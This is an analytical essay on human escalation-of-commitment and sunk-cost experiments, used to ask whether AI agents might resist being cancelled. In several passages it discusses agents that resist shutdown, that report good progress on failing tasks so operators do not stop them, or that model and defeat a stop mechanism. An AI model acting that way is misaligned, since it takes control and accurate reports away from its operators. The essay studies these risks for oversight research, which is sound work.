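# Escalation of commitment in human projects as evidence about AI agents' resistance to cancellation

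## What escalation of commitment is and why it is compared with AI agents

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. For example, a company might pay for another year of a software system that has missed every deadline, or a city might keep digging a tunnel at three times the planned cost, while the people in charge argue against anyone who wants to cancel the project. Management researchers have studied the pattern since the 1970s, when Staw tested for it in a laboratory exercise about a business investment (*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 1976). Researchers now ask whether it also occurs in AI agents that run on language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

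People resist stopping projects in which they have invested, and language models learn from text that people wrote. An AI agent may therefore resist cancellation, and may resist it more as its work accumulates. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) argue in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* that models "may inherit" human biases, including escalation of commitment, because their training data comes from human beings. They apply this idea to investment decisions and make no claim about an agent that works against its own cancellation. Such resistance matters more in practice than over-investment, which wastes money, because an agent that acts against its operators' decision to stop it is at least partly out of their control.

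A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards an assigned goal. It searches the web, runs code or edits a file, takes in the result, and produces the next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Developers make the model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent by giving it examples to imitate and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code. The model could pick up a human habit of persistence at either stage, and post-training could also weaken that habit.

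Written out in full, the inference depends on more than its short form suggests. All of the following have to hold:

- What people have already spent makes them likelier to continue, over and above what they still stand to gain.
- Training carries that tendency from the text into what the model does, and not only into what the model can describe.
- The causes of the tendency in people, such as the wish to defend one's own earlier decision, have some counterpart in an agent's situation.
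- An agent that would choose to continue will also act against somebody else who has decided to stop it.
- The strength of that reaction rises with the amount of work already done.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Business students overspending on a failing division would support the claim about people, but not the one about agents and cancellation. The claim about training is also less obvious than it looks, because human text contains many examples of people putting more money into failing projects and many warnings against doing so, and a model could learn from either.

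### Sunk costs, self-justification and accountability

Definitions of escalation differ in whether they presuppose a mistake. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a phrase from the management literature, "'carrying on' with questionable or failing courses of action". Under this definition, a person who carries on has escalated even if doing so was sensible. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, define escalation more narrowly as investing beyond the point where benefits equal costs. The usual account blames a series of decision errors, but Radzicki and colleagues describe a mathematical model of repeated funding decisions that can produce escalation without any such error. Evidence that a person or a program escalates, even in this narrower sense, is therefore not enough to show that it reasons badly.

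A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. If a firm can resell a machine for half of what it paid, only the other half is sunk. The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of what has been spent, with future costs and benefits held equal. Two managers with identical prospects should make the same choice even if one has spent 8 million and the other 1 million, so any difference between their choices is the sunk-cost effect.

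Self-justification, which means continuing in order to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right, is a different cause of similar behavior. If a manager inherits a failing project, the sunk cost is unchanged, but the new manager has no earlier decision to defend. If the new manager closes the project where the old one would have carried on, the size of the past spending cannot explain the difference. To separate the two causes, experimenters let some subjects make the original choice and tell others that somebody else made it.

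How an organisation judges its managers can increase or reduce the pressure to continue a failing project. Under outcome accountability, it judges a decision by how it turns out, while under process accountability it judges how well the manager made it. A manager who answers for outcomes has a personal reason to keep a failing project alive, because closing it turns a possible failure into a certain one attributed to them. A manager who answers for the process can close the project and still defend the original decision if the reasoning was sound at the time.

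Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, suggests that commitment can keep growing because people who suffer a setback can often recoup the loss by investing more in the same course of action. Each loss therefore gives them a reason to invest more, and if the larger investment also goes badly, the same reasoning applies to a larger loss.

### When continuing is the right choice

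Whether a particular decision to continue is a mistake depends on a comparison that leaves past spending out. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, give the textbook norm, which is to invest only when future benefits exceed future costs. A full version also has to count what else the same resources could do. Continue only if

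$$B - C > A$$

where $B$ is the expected future benefit of the project, $C$ is the cost that remains, and $A$ is the value of the best alternative after its own costs. "Expected" means weighted by probability: a 30 per cent chance of earning 10 million, and otherwise nothing, counts as 3 million.

Suppose a company has spent 8 million on a project that it expects to return 3 million once finished. If it stops now, it pays nothing more and recovers nothing. The table, in millions, compares two versions of the project that differ only in how much the company still has to pay.

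| | 4 million still to pay | 2 million still to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected future return | 3 | 3 |
| Remaining cost | 4 | 2 |
| Net value of continuing | −1 | +1 |
| Final balance after finishing | −9 | −7 |
| Final balance after stopping now | −8 | −8 |

The company should stop if it still has 4 million to pay, but continue if it has only 2 million to pay and no other use of the money would net more than 1 million. The 8 million already spent should not affect the decision, because it lowers the final balance by the same amount whether the company continues or stops.

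The company should still finish the project in the right-hand column, even though it will have paid 10 million in total for something worth 3 million. A manager who learned about sunk costs and then closed every project that went badly over budget would get this case wrong. An experiment that treats every decision to continue as an error could make the same mistake.

Past work should affect the decision when it lowers the remaining cost. If the earlier 8 million bought foundations that the company would otherwise have to pay for now, the 2 million figure already includes their benefit. The company would be counting that benefit twice if it added that it would be a shame to waste the foundations. A project's history can also help predict its remaining cost. If the first 8 million went on work budgeted at 5 million, the estimate of 2 million for the rest is probably too low, and the overrun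 is a reason to stop. Penalties for breaking contracts and the resale value of equipment also belong in the comparison, because they depend on what the company does next.

It is hard to tell from the outside why someone persists with a project. The remaining cost usually falls as work gets done, so a project near its end is often worth finishing even when past spending is ignored. Psychologists also describe a completion effect, in which people are more willing to continue because the project is nearly finished, regardless of how much has been spent. A manager who continues through the last tenth of a project may have correctly judged that finishing is worth the remaining cost, may simply want to complete it, or may be unwilling to write off what has already been spent.

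AI agents have a further legitimate reason to keep an old plan. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models an agent that discovers partway through a task that its plan no longer works. The agent can repair the plan, replace it, or abandon the goal for an outside option such as handing the problem to a human. Tewari adds a penalty for every step that a revision changes, because supervisors may have approved the old plan and other agents may have planned their own work around it. The comparison between these options does not include effort already spent.

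In an invented example, suppose a fresh plan is worth 10 units, minus 2 for producing it, and changes eight steps. A repaired plan is worth 8, minus 1 for producing it, and changes two steps. If changing steps has no penalty, the fresh plan wins by 8 to 7. If each changed step subtracts half a unit, the repaired plan wins by 6 to 4. Tewari shows that under repeated disruptions, when revisions carry a penalty, the best policy can be to keep executing a plan that the agent would never choose if it were starting fresh. An observer could easily mistake this for a sunk-cost effect. But in Tewari's model, once drawing up a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep the old one is that other parties rely on it, and language models are reducing that effort. The model is a theory of what agents should do and contains no evidence about their actual behavior.

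### Choosing to continue and acting against a stop

Everything so far concerns a decision-maker who is free to choose whether to continue. Choosing to continue in that position is persistence, whereas resistance to cancellation is acting to prevent, delay or reverse another party's decision to stop. A project manager who votes to spend another 2 million has persisted. If the board then closes the project and the manager hides the closure notice from the contractors so that work goes on, the manager has resisted cancellation.

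An agent can persist in a task without resisting cancellation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog on a walk that picks up something disgusting because it prefers eating it to not eating it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent could likewise continue a hopeless task for as long as nobody intervenes and stop at once when somebody does. Its persistence before the request therefore doesn't establish what it will do afterward.

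Thorstad also distinguishes two requirements that discussions of an off-switch tend to treat as one. An agent should shut down when asked, and it should not try to prevent the request. An agent can break the second requirement without disobeying an order, for example by reporting good progress on a failing task so that its operators see no reason to cancel it. Human managers can do the same, and a study that looked only for open disobedience would miss it.

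The difference is partly one of authority, because a person who persists with her own project overrules nobody. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) separates the question of who may stop what, and against whose objection, from the technical means of stopping. Perez observes that laws have long been based on the expectation that people will evade orders to stop and that machines will stay inert. A train resists its brakes only through momentum, but a capable agent could model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

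Most laboratory studies of escalation measure only persistence. In the usual method, as Wallis and Wallis describe it, subjects read a short written scenario and make a single judgement about whether to reinvest or how much. Nobody in the scenario orders them to stop. Tests on language models have largely kept this form. Barkett and colleagues ask a model how it would divide research money between two divisions of a company, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* asks a model how strongly it intends to change a past decision. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to real agent work because it measures whether a search agent changes strategy after a run of dead ends, but the agent still makes that choice itself. The study also measures persistence with a method, and an agent may readily drop a method while still pursuing the goal.

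Resistance to cancellation does not require any attachment to past work. The best-known argument for expecting it, which Thorstad sets out in order to criticise, does not depend on human habits or sunk costs. It holds that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent that pursues some goal is likely to avoid shutdown, as much in its first minute as after a month. Thorstad objects that this conclusion needs further premises about everything the agent values. An agent may have several goals, and respect for human preferences could be among them and could outweigh the advantage of staying switched on.

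It also makes the original inference harder to test. In the worked example, the value of continuing rises from −1 million to +1 million as the remaining cost falls from 4 million to 2 million. An agent with no sunk-cost bias and no particular respect for its operators would therefore lose more from cancellation late in a project than early. It might well resist harder as its work accumulated, which the inherited human pattern would also predict. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to hold the remaining cost and expected return fixed, vary only what the agent has already put in, and have someone else order the agent to stop.

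## The 1976 investment experiment: responsibility, self-justification and accountability

If people continue failing projects partly to defend their own earlier decisions, someone who chose a project should put more money into it than someone who inherited it. Staw tested that prediction in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. His subjects, 240 business students, played the part of a manager deciding how a company should invest. The exercise had four steps:

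1. The student reads about a company with two divisions that could each receive more money.
2. One division gets the first allocation. Some students choose the division themselves, while others learn that another member of the company has already chosen it.
3. The student learns how that division has done since. Staw gave some students bad results and others good ones.
4. The student decides how much of a second sum the same division should get.

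Staw varied who made the first choice independently of how it turned out, which gave him four groups. The comparisons in the table follow the summary of his result in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984).

| Who made the first choice | How it turned out | What the student has to defend | Second allocation to the same division |
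| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The student | Badly | A choice that failed | The largest of the four groups |
| Someone else | Badly | Nothing | Significantly less than students who had chosen |
| The student | Well | Nothing, because the results already support the choice | No significant difference from students who inherited the choice |
| Someone else | Well | Nothing | No significant difference from students who had chosen |

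Staw's argument depends on the students who picked a division and then saw it fail, but their large allocation would prove little without the other three groups for comparison. Some people might give more to any failing division because it seems to need help. Others might believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely (the gambler's fallacy). Both would spend more after a failure regardless of who made the first choice. People who value consistency would keep backing their own choice whether it had failed or succeeded.

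To separate these explanations, let $D_{\text{failure}}$ be the amount by which students who made the first choice outspend students who inherited it, when the division has done badly. Let $D_{\text{success}}$ be the same difference when the division has done well. If only the gambler's fallacy is at work, both differences are zero. If only consistency is at work, both are positive and equal. Self-justification predicts

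$$D_{\text{failure}} > D_{\text{success}}$$

because only a failure gives the student something to defend. According to Rice (2010), in *Escalation of commitment behaviour*, a critical history of the field, Staw held that self-justification was the only one of these explanations to predict such a pattern. In his experiment $D_{\text{failure}}$ was clearly positive, and $D_{\text{success}}$ was too small to distinguish from zero.

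This comparison can also reveal an error even though continuing is sometimes the right decision. Students who chose a failing division and students who inherited it had the same information about the company, so the same allocation was best for both groups. Because their average allocations differed, at least one group gave the wrong amount on average. The comparison does not establish which group did, and the students who inherited the failure may have given too little.

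The students made a single decision about a fictional company, with none of their own money or reputation at stake. Of two recorded attempts to repeat Staw's experiment since 2021, one failed and the other had mixed results. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. In 1977, according to Rice, Staw and Fox described commitment that rose, fell and then rose again. They called escalation unstable and expected reinvestment to stop eventually, though Staw's later work dropped that expectation. That fluctuation would be hard to reconcile with the view that commitment grows steadily as work accumulates.

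### Why people would pay to defend a decision

Staw took the idea of self-justification from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In one type of experiment, researchers got people to argue against their own opinions or eat something unpleasant without offering enough reward to explain why they agreed. The participants couldn't undo what they had done, so they changed their opinion of it.

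Rice repeats Staw's example from the Vietnam War. Some young men joined the Reserve Officers Training Corps, a military training programme for students, to delay being drafted. They then drew draft lottery numbers so high that the army was unlikely to call them up. They had committed themselves to training they turned out not to need, and their opinion of it was the easiest thing left to change.

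Investors can also spend more money to try to make the original decision come out right. Staw therefore changed one of the two conditions that dissonance researchers had set. He kept the requirement that the person feel responsible for the bad consequences, but changed the requirement that the consequences be more or less irreversible. Money already invested is gone, but a later success could still earn it back or at least save face, and the person has to believe this is possible.

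The theory therefore predicts that people who chose a failing project will invest more if they think it can recover. If they see no hope of recovery, they have no reason to invest, so the theory predicts that they will play down the loss or blame other people and outside events instead. People who inherited the project did not choose it, so self-justification gives them no reason to add money even if recovery is possible.

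The company had spent the same amount whoever approved it, so the gap between the two groups of students after a failure is evidence that personal responsibility for the decision matters, in addition to any effect of the money. Staw didn't compare large past investments with small ones, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the amount spent also matters.

An obvious remedy is to have one person start a project and another decide whether it continues. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this advice in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* and found support for it only under some conditions.

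Wallis and Wallis, crediting Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, object that the experiment mixes up responsibility with preference, which is one reason for caution about the remedy. Students who choose a division presumably prefer it, whereas some students who inherit the choice would have picked the other one.

Suppose, hypothetically, that students give 12 million of the second sum to the division they prefer and 8 million to the other, and that nobody feels any need to defend a decision. The students who chose a division all prefer it, so they give it an average of 12 million. If the students who inherited that division are evenly split in their preferences, they give it an average of 10 million. The experimenter could easily attribute the 2 million gap between the groups to self-justification.

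Preference might even explain why there was no gap after a success. Good results could win over the students who would have picked the other division, while bad results would confirm their doubts. An experimenter could test this by asking the students who inherit a choice which division they would have picked, then comparing only those who agree with the original choice against those who made it. If the gap disappeared, preference would explain it without self-justification.

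### Managers who answer to other people

Self-justification in its original form is largely private, since the student wants to believe they decided well. Managers also have to convince other people, some of whom can fire them or shut down their projects. In his 1981 review, Staw describes an experiment he ran with Fox on this kind of pressure, *The Trapped Administrator* (1979). Business students played administrators who had to allocate resources to a policy. Fox and Staw varied the administrator's job security and the resistance to the policy, and measured how much the students allocated.

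The two pressures could plausibly reinforce each other. An administrator with a secure job can admit that a policy has failed and move on, but one whose job is insecure may lose it over the admission. If others opposed the policy from the start, giving it up also means conceding that they were right. The theory began with the need to prove oneself to oneself, and Rice's history connects this experiment with the addition of "external justification", the need to prove oneself to others.

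This is the closest these early experiments come to a manager whose project is under threat, but it still measures persistence rather than resistance to cancellation. The opponents in the scenario dislike the policy but have not cancelled it, and the administrator still has the authority to allocate more money to it. No participant received an order to stop, so the experiment could not record whether an insecure administrator would ignore such an order, delay it or hide bad results to prevent it. The scenario also threatens the administrator's job as much as the policy, and a person might fight hard to keep the job while caring little about the policy.

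Outcome accountability can produce escalation even in a manager who has no wish to defend anything and makes no error of reasoning. Suppose that a manager loses 10 units of career prospects if a project fails now and 11 if it fails next year after more spending. Continuing offers a 20 per cent chance of a rescue that costs the manager nothing. The expected loss from continuing is

$$0.8 \times 11 = 8.8$$

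which is less than the certain loss of 10 from stopping. The manager does better by continuing even if the company is throwing its money away. Under process accountability, stopping for good reasons would cost the manager nothing.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making decision-makers more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Three worked best:

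- They made a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding. Someone with less to fear from a failure has less reason to deny it.
- They set minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them. The decision-maker commits to a standard before there is a failure to explain away.
- They judged people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, which is process accountability.

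All three measures helped, which fits the self-justification account, since each makes it less personally damaging to admit that the project has failed. But each would also work on a manager who is only protecting a career, as in the calculation above, so the result does not show whether the motive is pride or self-interest. Barton and colleagues, however, found no support for the advice to reduce the risks that managers face when they fail, which is close to the first of Simonson and Staw's measures.

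Preset targets also have a drawback, because some projects that miss them are still worth finishing. A measure that reduces investment therefore does not necessarily improve decisions, and a good test of one would include some failing projects that ought to continue.

Wider research on accountability does not support simply making managers explain themselves more often. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed studies of many kinds of judgement and found that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on ground rules such as what people have to answer for. Having to explain a decision can make a person think harder, but someone who has already taken a position can put the extra thought into defending it.

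*Choice, Accountability, and Effortful Processing in Escalation Situations* supports this with an experiment in which participants made repeated decisions and kept getting bad news. The researchers varied whether participants had made the initial choice and whether they were accountable, and used reading times to measure how much effort they put into processing information. Participants who had made the initial choice and were also accountable escalated in the later stages, and their processing effort partly explained the effect of accountability on escalation. Inattention therefore does not explain why they escalated. The result also suggests that Staw's experiment could have missed some of the effect of accountability by measuring only one follow-up decision, since the effect may take several rounds of bad news to appear.

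### Escalation by people with nothing to defend

In *Escalating Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Whyte (1993) found that people escalated even when they had no personal responsibility for the original decision, which self-justification alone does not explain. He tested a rival account by giving individuals and groups six investment scenarios in which a company had already put substantial funds into a failing course of action. Investing more would probably make the loss worse but might reverse it.

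Whyte's explanation comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a starting point, called the reference point. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses. As Wallis and Wallis describe Whyte's hypothesis, a person who has received bad news about an investment sees only losses ahead, and so prefers a gamble that might erase those losses to a smaller loss that is certain.

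Suppose a company has spent 8 million and can either stop or spend another 2 million. The extra spending has a 20 per cent chance of bringing back the full 10 million, and otherwise brings back nothing. In millions, the choice looks like this:

| | Counting from the start of the project | Counting from today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A certain loss of 8 | No gain or loss |
| Continue, 20% chance | Break even | A gain of 8 |
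| Continue, 80% chance | A loss of 10 | A loss of 2 |
| Average result of continuing | −8 | 0 |

On average, continuing and stopping come to the same amount in either column. But people do not feel a loss of 10 million as ten times worse than a loss of 1 million, because each further million hurts a little less than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to let the pain of a loss equal its square root. Counting from the start of the project, stopping hurts by $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, while continuing hurts on average by

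$$0.8 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 2.53$$

so this person continues. They would still continue if the chance of rescue were only 15 per cent, although on average that would cost the company half a million more than stopping.

A person who counts gains and losses from today makes the opposite choice. If the pleasure of a gain also equals its square root, continuing brings an average pleasure of $0.2 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 0.57$ and an average pain of $0.8 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.13$, so this person stops. Both people face the same future payments and the same chances, and differ only in whether they have accepted the first 8 million as gone.

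This calculation doesn't depend on who approved the 8 million. A new manager who counts the project's earlier loss should be as tempted to gamble as the old manager was. But prospect theory could also accommodate Staw's result if people who inherit a project are more likely to measure gains and losses from the day they take over. Responsibility would then affect their decisions by changing the reference point, even if nobody wanted to prove that they had been right.

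Whyte's finding therefore suggests that self-justification does not fully explain escalation, though it may contribute. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (Schoorman and Holahan, 1996) reports an experiment on 257 undergraduates with a similar implication. The experiment tested whether escalation requires a person to have made the initial choice, to be responsible for the outcome and to have received bad results. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it could occur without them.

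It is hard to say whether self-justification or prospect theory explains more of the escalation. Morgan and Hansen (2006) argue in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* that earlier comparisons described the choice differently to different groups, which made some subjects more likely to see it in terms of losses. When they removed those differences, prospect theory predicted escalation better than self-justification did, at least in the financial setting they tested.

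Wallis and Wallis tried to compare the two accounts directly with a dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. They told some players how much they would lose unless they bid again, and others that they could either bid again or admit their error and stop. The difference between these groups was not statistically significant, but with only 23 people spread over four versions of the game, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

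People escalate even when they did not make the original decision, and Whyte's explanation requires only a decision-maker who counts losses from the start of the project and takes risks to avoid them. This weakens the objection that the human evidence cannot apply to AI agents because a program has no pride and so cannot escalate. Whether language models count losses this way or take risks to avoid them is a separate question, as is how much of the human effect comes from the money itself.

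## Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft: money spent and nearness to completion

Staw's experiment left open whether spending money in itself makes people stick with a project. Testing this requires varying how much people have paid while keeping everything else equal. Arkes and Blumer ran such a test at a theatre ticket window and reported it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985).

The Ohio University Theater's ticket seller charged the first 60 people who asked for a 1982–83 season ticket either the normal $15 or $2 or $7 less, in a random order fixed beforehand, and explained the discount as a promotion. Everyone had asked for a ticket before hearing about any discount, so the three groups should have been equally keen on theatre. After each performance Arkes and Blumer collected the colour-coded ticket stubs. They left out six people who had bought tickets as couples, because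 partners who had paid different prices would decide together whether to go.

| Price paid | Buyers counted | Average tickets used, first five plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 |

The money was spent whether or not the ticket holder attended, yet people who had paid full price used significantly more tickets than either discount group. The difference lasted about six months. Over the last five plays of the season, the groups did not differ significantly.

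The evidence is rather weak for such a well-known result. Price had no significant effect in the analysis of the whole season. The finding comes from separate comparisons for the first half, in which Arkes and Blumer tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The buyers who saved $7 also went almost exactly as often as those who saved $2, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount spent.

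Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that a higher price could also suggest better plays. Arkes and Blumer's own questionnaires lend this some support, though Arkes and Blumer read the results differently. They asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another, that both fell on the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. In another version, the student had won a free trip and was told what each was worth, and 44 of 86 still chose the $100 one. These students had paid nothing for either trip, so the higher price may have made the $100 trip look better.

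Their test of economics teaching is hard to interpret for the same reason. Students whose economics course had just covered sunk costs chose the $100 trip about as often as students who had never studied economics (20 of 61 against 22 of 61). The lesson may have had no effect on them, or they too may have taken the price as a sign of quality.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed the signal in an online experiment with 1,806 people. Participants bought a ticket to a paid counting task, knowing in advance that the price would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Raising the price by $2 kept them at the task about 1.1 minutes longer, on an average of 13.8 minutes, and the effect was of borderline statistical significance. Earlier field experiments with water purification, mosquito nets and tutorials had found no effect of price on use, although one in Ecuador found better attendance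 at schools where families had to pay for uniforms. Money already paid seems to have little effect, if any, on how much people use what they bought.

### The unfinished aircraft and the wish not to appear wasteful

Arkes and Blumer found a far larger difference when they asked students about an imaginary company. In one version, the student is the president of an airline company that has invested 10 million dollars in developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 per cent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the research funds to finish their own plane. In the other version, the company has spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggests using its last million dollars to build one, even though the other firm's better plane is already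 on sale. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

A plane that costs 1 million to develop may sound worse than one that costs 10 million. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran the second version again with 10 million in place of 1 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But the change also made the future cost ten times larger. A student could sensibly refuse the first proposal because the plane sounds shoddy and the second because it is expensive, so the repeat does not fully rule out the plane's perceived quality as the reason for the first refusals.

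Other students rated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average with the project under way, and at 34 with nothing spent. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism encouraged people to continue or followed from their decision to do so. Either way, a 7-point gap looks too small to explain why 85 per cent of one group and 17 per cent of the other would pay.

Their explanation is that people do not want to appear wasteful. Stopping a project means admitting that the money already spent on it was wasted, and spending more delays that admission. They tested this with a case in which there is no project to continue. Someone buys a TV dinner on sale for $3, then an identical one for $5 because a friend is coming. The friend cancels after both dinners are cooked, and one must be thrown away. Most students had no preference, but 21 said they would eat the $5 dinner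 and only 2 the $3 dinner. The dinners are identical and the $8 is already spent, so those who preferred the $5 dinner probably did so because throwing away the more expensive one feels more wasteful.

The same wish can make people turn down a good purchase if it would make an earlier one look like a waste. In another vignette, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000, either on delivery trucks or on a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a better press for $10,000. Of the students told that the money had gone on trucks, 77 per cent would take the offer, against 53 per cent of those told it had gone on a press, even though the offered press was the same proportional improvement over the company's current press in both versions.

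Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated a later experiment by Arkes that varied only how wasteful it would be to quit. A company has spent $80,000 on cloth for a tent, the work is 90 per cent complete, and a competitor's tent is better. If the owner gives up, the cloth will sell for $10,000, in one version as scrap and in the other to a roofer who can use it as a tarpaulin. In the original study, which used smaller sums, 88 per cent of people continued when the cloth would be sold as scrap and 66 per cent when it would go to the roofer. With 659 participants, Zhu and Feldman found a difference in the same direction, but it was at most about nine percentage points. Participants still rated avoiding waste as their most important reason, and it probably does influence them, but less than they think.

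### Separating the money from the progress

The president with the unfinished plane has spent millions and nearly finished, while neither is true of the president with the employee's suggestion. So the vignette cannot show whether students chose to continue because of the money already spent or because they wanted to finish. Conlon and Garland (1993) noticed this and varied money spent and nearness to completion independently in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*.

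In their first experiment, 582 business students read about a company with a 10 million dollar budget for a material that would scramble sonar signals around submarines. The scenario gave the amount spent as 1, 5 or 9 million and the share completed as 10, 50 or 90 per cent, in every combination, and left out one or both facts for some students. Each student then stated, as a percentage, how likely they were to authorise the next million.

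| Already spent | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 57.0 | 59.8 | 66.1 |
| 5 million | 58.2 | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| 9 million | 60.7 | 59.8 | 74.6 |

Willingness was highest near the end of the project at every level of spending. Nearness to completion had a statistically significant effect, but the amount spent did not.

Money already spent did seem to matter when Conlon and Garland asked students how likely they were to authorise all the money left in the budget. Students who had spent 9 million put the probability at 60 per cent on average, against 37 per cent for those who had spent 1 million. But the first group had only 1 million left to commit, while the second had 9 million. In a second experiment, with 226 students and the original aircraft story, half the scenarios mentioned no budget. In the other half, students had spent either 1 million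 of a 10 million budget or 9 million of an 18 million budget, so 9 million always remained. The effect of money spent disappeared from every measure, but the effect of nearness to completion remained.

Conlon and Garland suggest that as a project nears its end, finishing it replaces the manager's original goal of making money. In the first experiment, nearness to completion had this effect even when the competitor's product was worse than the company's own, so the students did not need a failure to explain away. In the second, it made no difference whether the student or the company's president had made the first investment, though Conlon and Garland doubt that a short classroom exercise made anyone feel responsible. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, found the same pattern among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students.

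These results don't show that the money has no effect, because the scenarios also indicate what the rest of the project will cost. If the first tenth of a job cost 9 million, the other nine tenths will cost 81 million at the same rate. The table shows that projection alongside the answers from the second experiment.

| Spent so far | Share complete | Cost to finish at the same rate | Probability of authorising the next million |
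| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10% | 9 million | 40.4% |
| 9 million | 10% | 81 million | 38.7% |
| 1 million | 90% | 0.1 million | 58.8% |
| 9 million | 90% | 1 million | 58.0% |

At any given stage of completion, heavy spending suggests that the remaining work will be expensive too, which should make a careful student less willing to continue. A sunk-cost effect would make students more willing, so the two effects could cancel out. The nearly identical answers might therefore come from students who ignored the money spent or from students who were influenced in both directions. Conlon and Garland concede that their more extreme combinations of spending and completion would suggest gross mismanagement in a real company.

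The projection also makes the wish to finish look more reasonable, though Conlon and Garland regard it as no more rational than honouring a sunk cost. The next million probably buys a finished product when the project is 90 per cent complete, but only part of one when it is 10 per cent complete. Sound judgement may therefore explain some of the roughly 19-point gap between early and late projects, and the completion effect in the strict sense would explain the rest. The original aircraft vignette avoids this problem because a million buys a plane in both versions, but in that vignette the money spent and the progress made rise together.

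Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, found that money spent and nearness to completion each affected commitment among 340 participants, and that the effect of money depended on how complete the project was. The relation between money and commitment was also curved, so an extra million did not always have the same effect. An experiment that compares only two levels of spending, as Conlon and Garland's second one did, can easily miss a curve. The completion effect is the more dependable of the two in these vignettes, but Moon's result is a good reason not to dismiss the effect of money.

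### Opposition early and late in a project

The two effects should make people oppose cancellation at different times. If the money already spent motivates them, their opposition should grow with every payment, even on an expensive project that has made no progress. If they want to finish, they should accept cancellation fairly easily until the project is nearly complete, then resist it strongly, even if the project cost little.

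Conlon and Garland illustrate the difference with a research manager who has surplus money for one of two projects. One has cost $12 million and is half finished, and the other has cost $200,000 and is a month from completion. A manager influenced by sunk costs would fund the first, while one who wants to finish things would fund the second. For a language-model agent, the equivalents might be a search that has run for ten hours and is still far from finished, and a five-minute job with one step left. A completion effect gives no reason to expect opposition to cancellation to grow during a task with no end point, such as watching a server for faults.

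Nearness to completion may also affect what people tell others about a project. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies that link a high level of completion to decision-makers' willingness to conceal negative information. Willingness to conceal such information is closer to resistance to cancellation than willingness to spend another million is.

Tests for a sunk-cost effect in AI agents face the same confound. Suppose the experimenter fixes the remaining work at one hour and varies the work already done. An agent that has worked for one hour is then half finished, while an agent that has worked for nine hours is nine-tenths finished. If the second agent opposes a stop more strongly, the cause could be either the time spent or the nearness to completion. One solution is to have the second agent spend eight of its nine hours on an approach it then has to discard. Both agents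 are then halfway through the useful work with an hour to go, and they differ only in the time they have spent. The experimenter would also have to convince the second agent that one more hour will be enough, because eight lost hours suggest a difficult task.

### Costs that somebody else paid

Arkes and Blumer expected waste to bother people more when the money or the decision was their own. They rewrote the aircraft vignette in the third person, about a company called Acme. In this version, 64 per cent of students would finish the plane and 5 per cent would start it, compared with 85 and 17 per cent when the student was the president. The gap between finishing and starting narrowed only from 68 to 59 percentage points. Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement.

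Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) used eight experiments with 6,076 participants to test whether people commit the sunk-cost fallacy when someone else made the investment. In one scenario, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, participants imagined taking a slice of cheesecake at a shared meal and finding it so rich that a couple of bites filled them up. Either they or a friend had bought the cake, for $15 in a sale or $60 at a bakery 45 minutes away. Participants were more likely to say they would finish the slice if the cake had cost more, even when the friend had paid.

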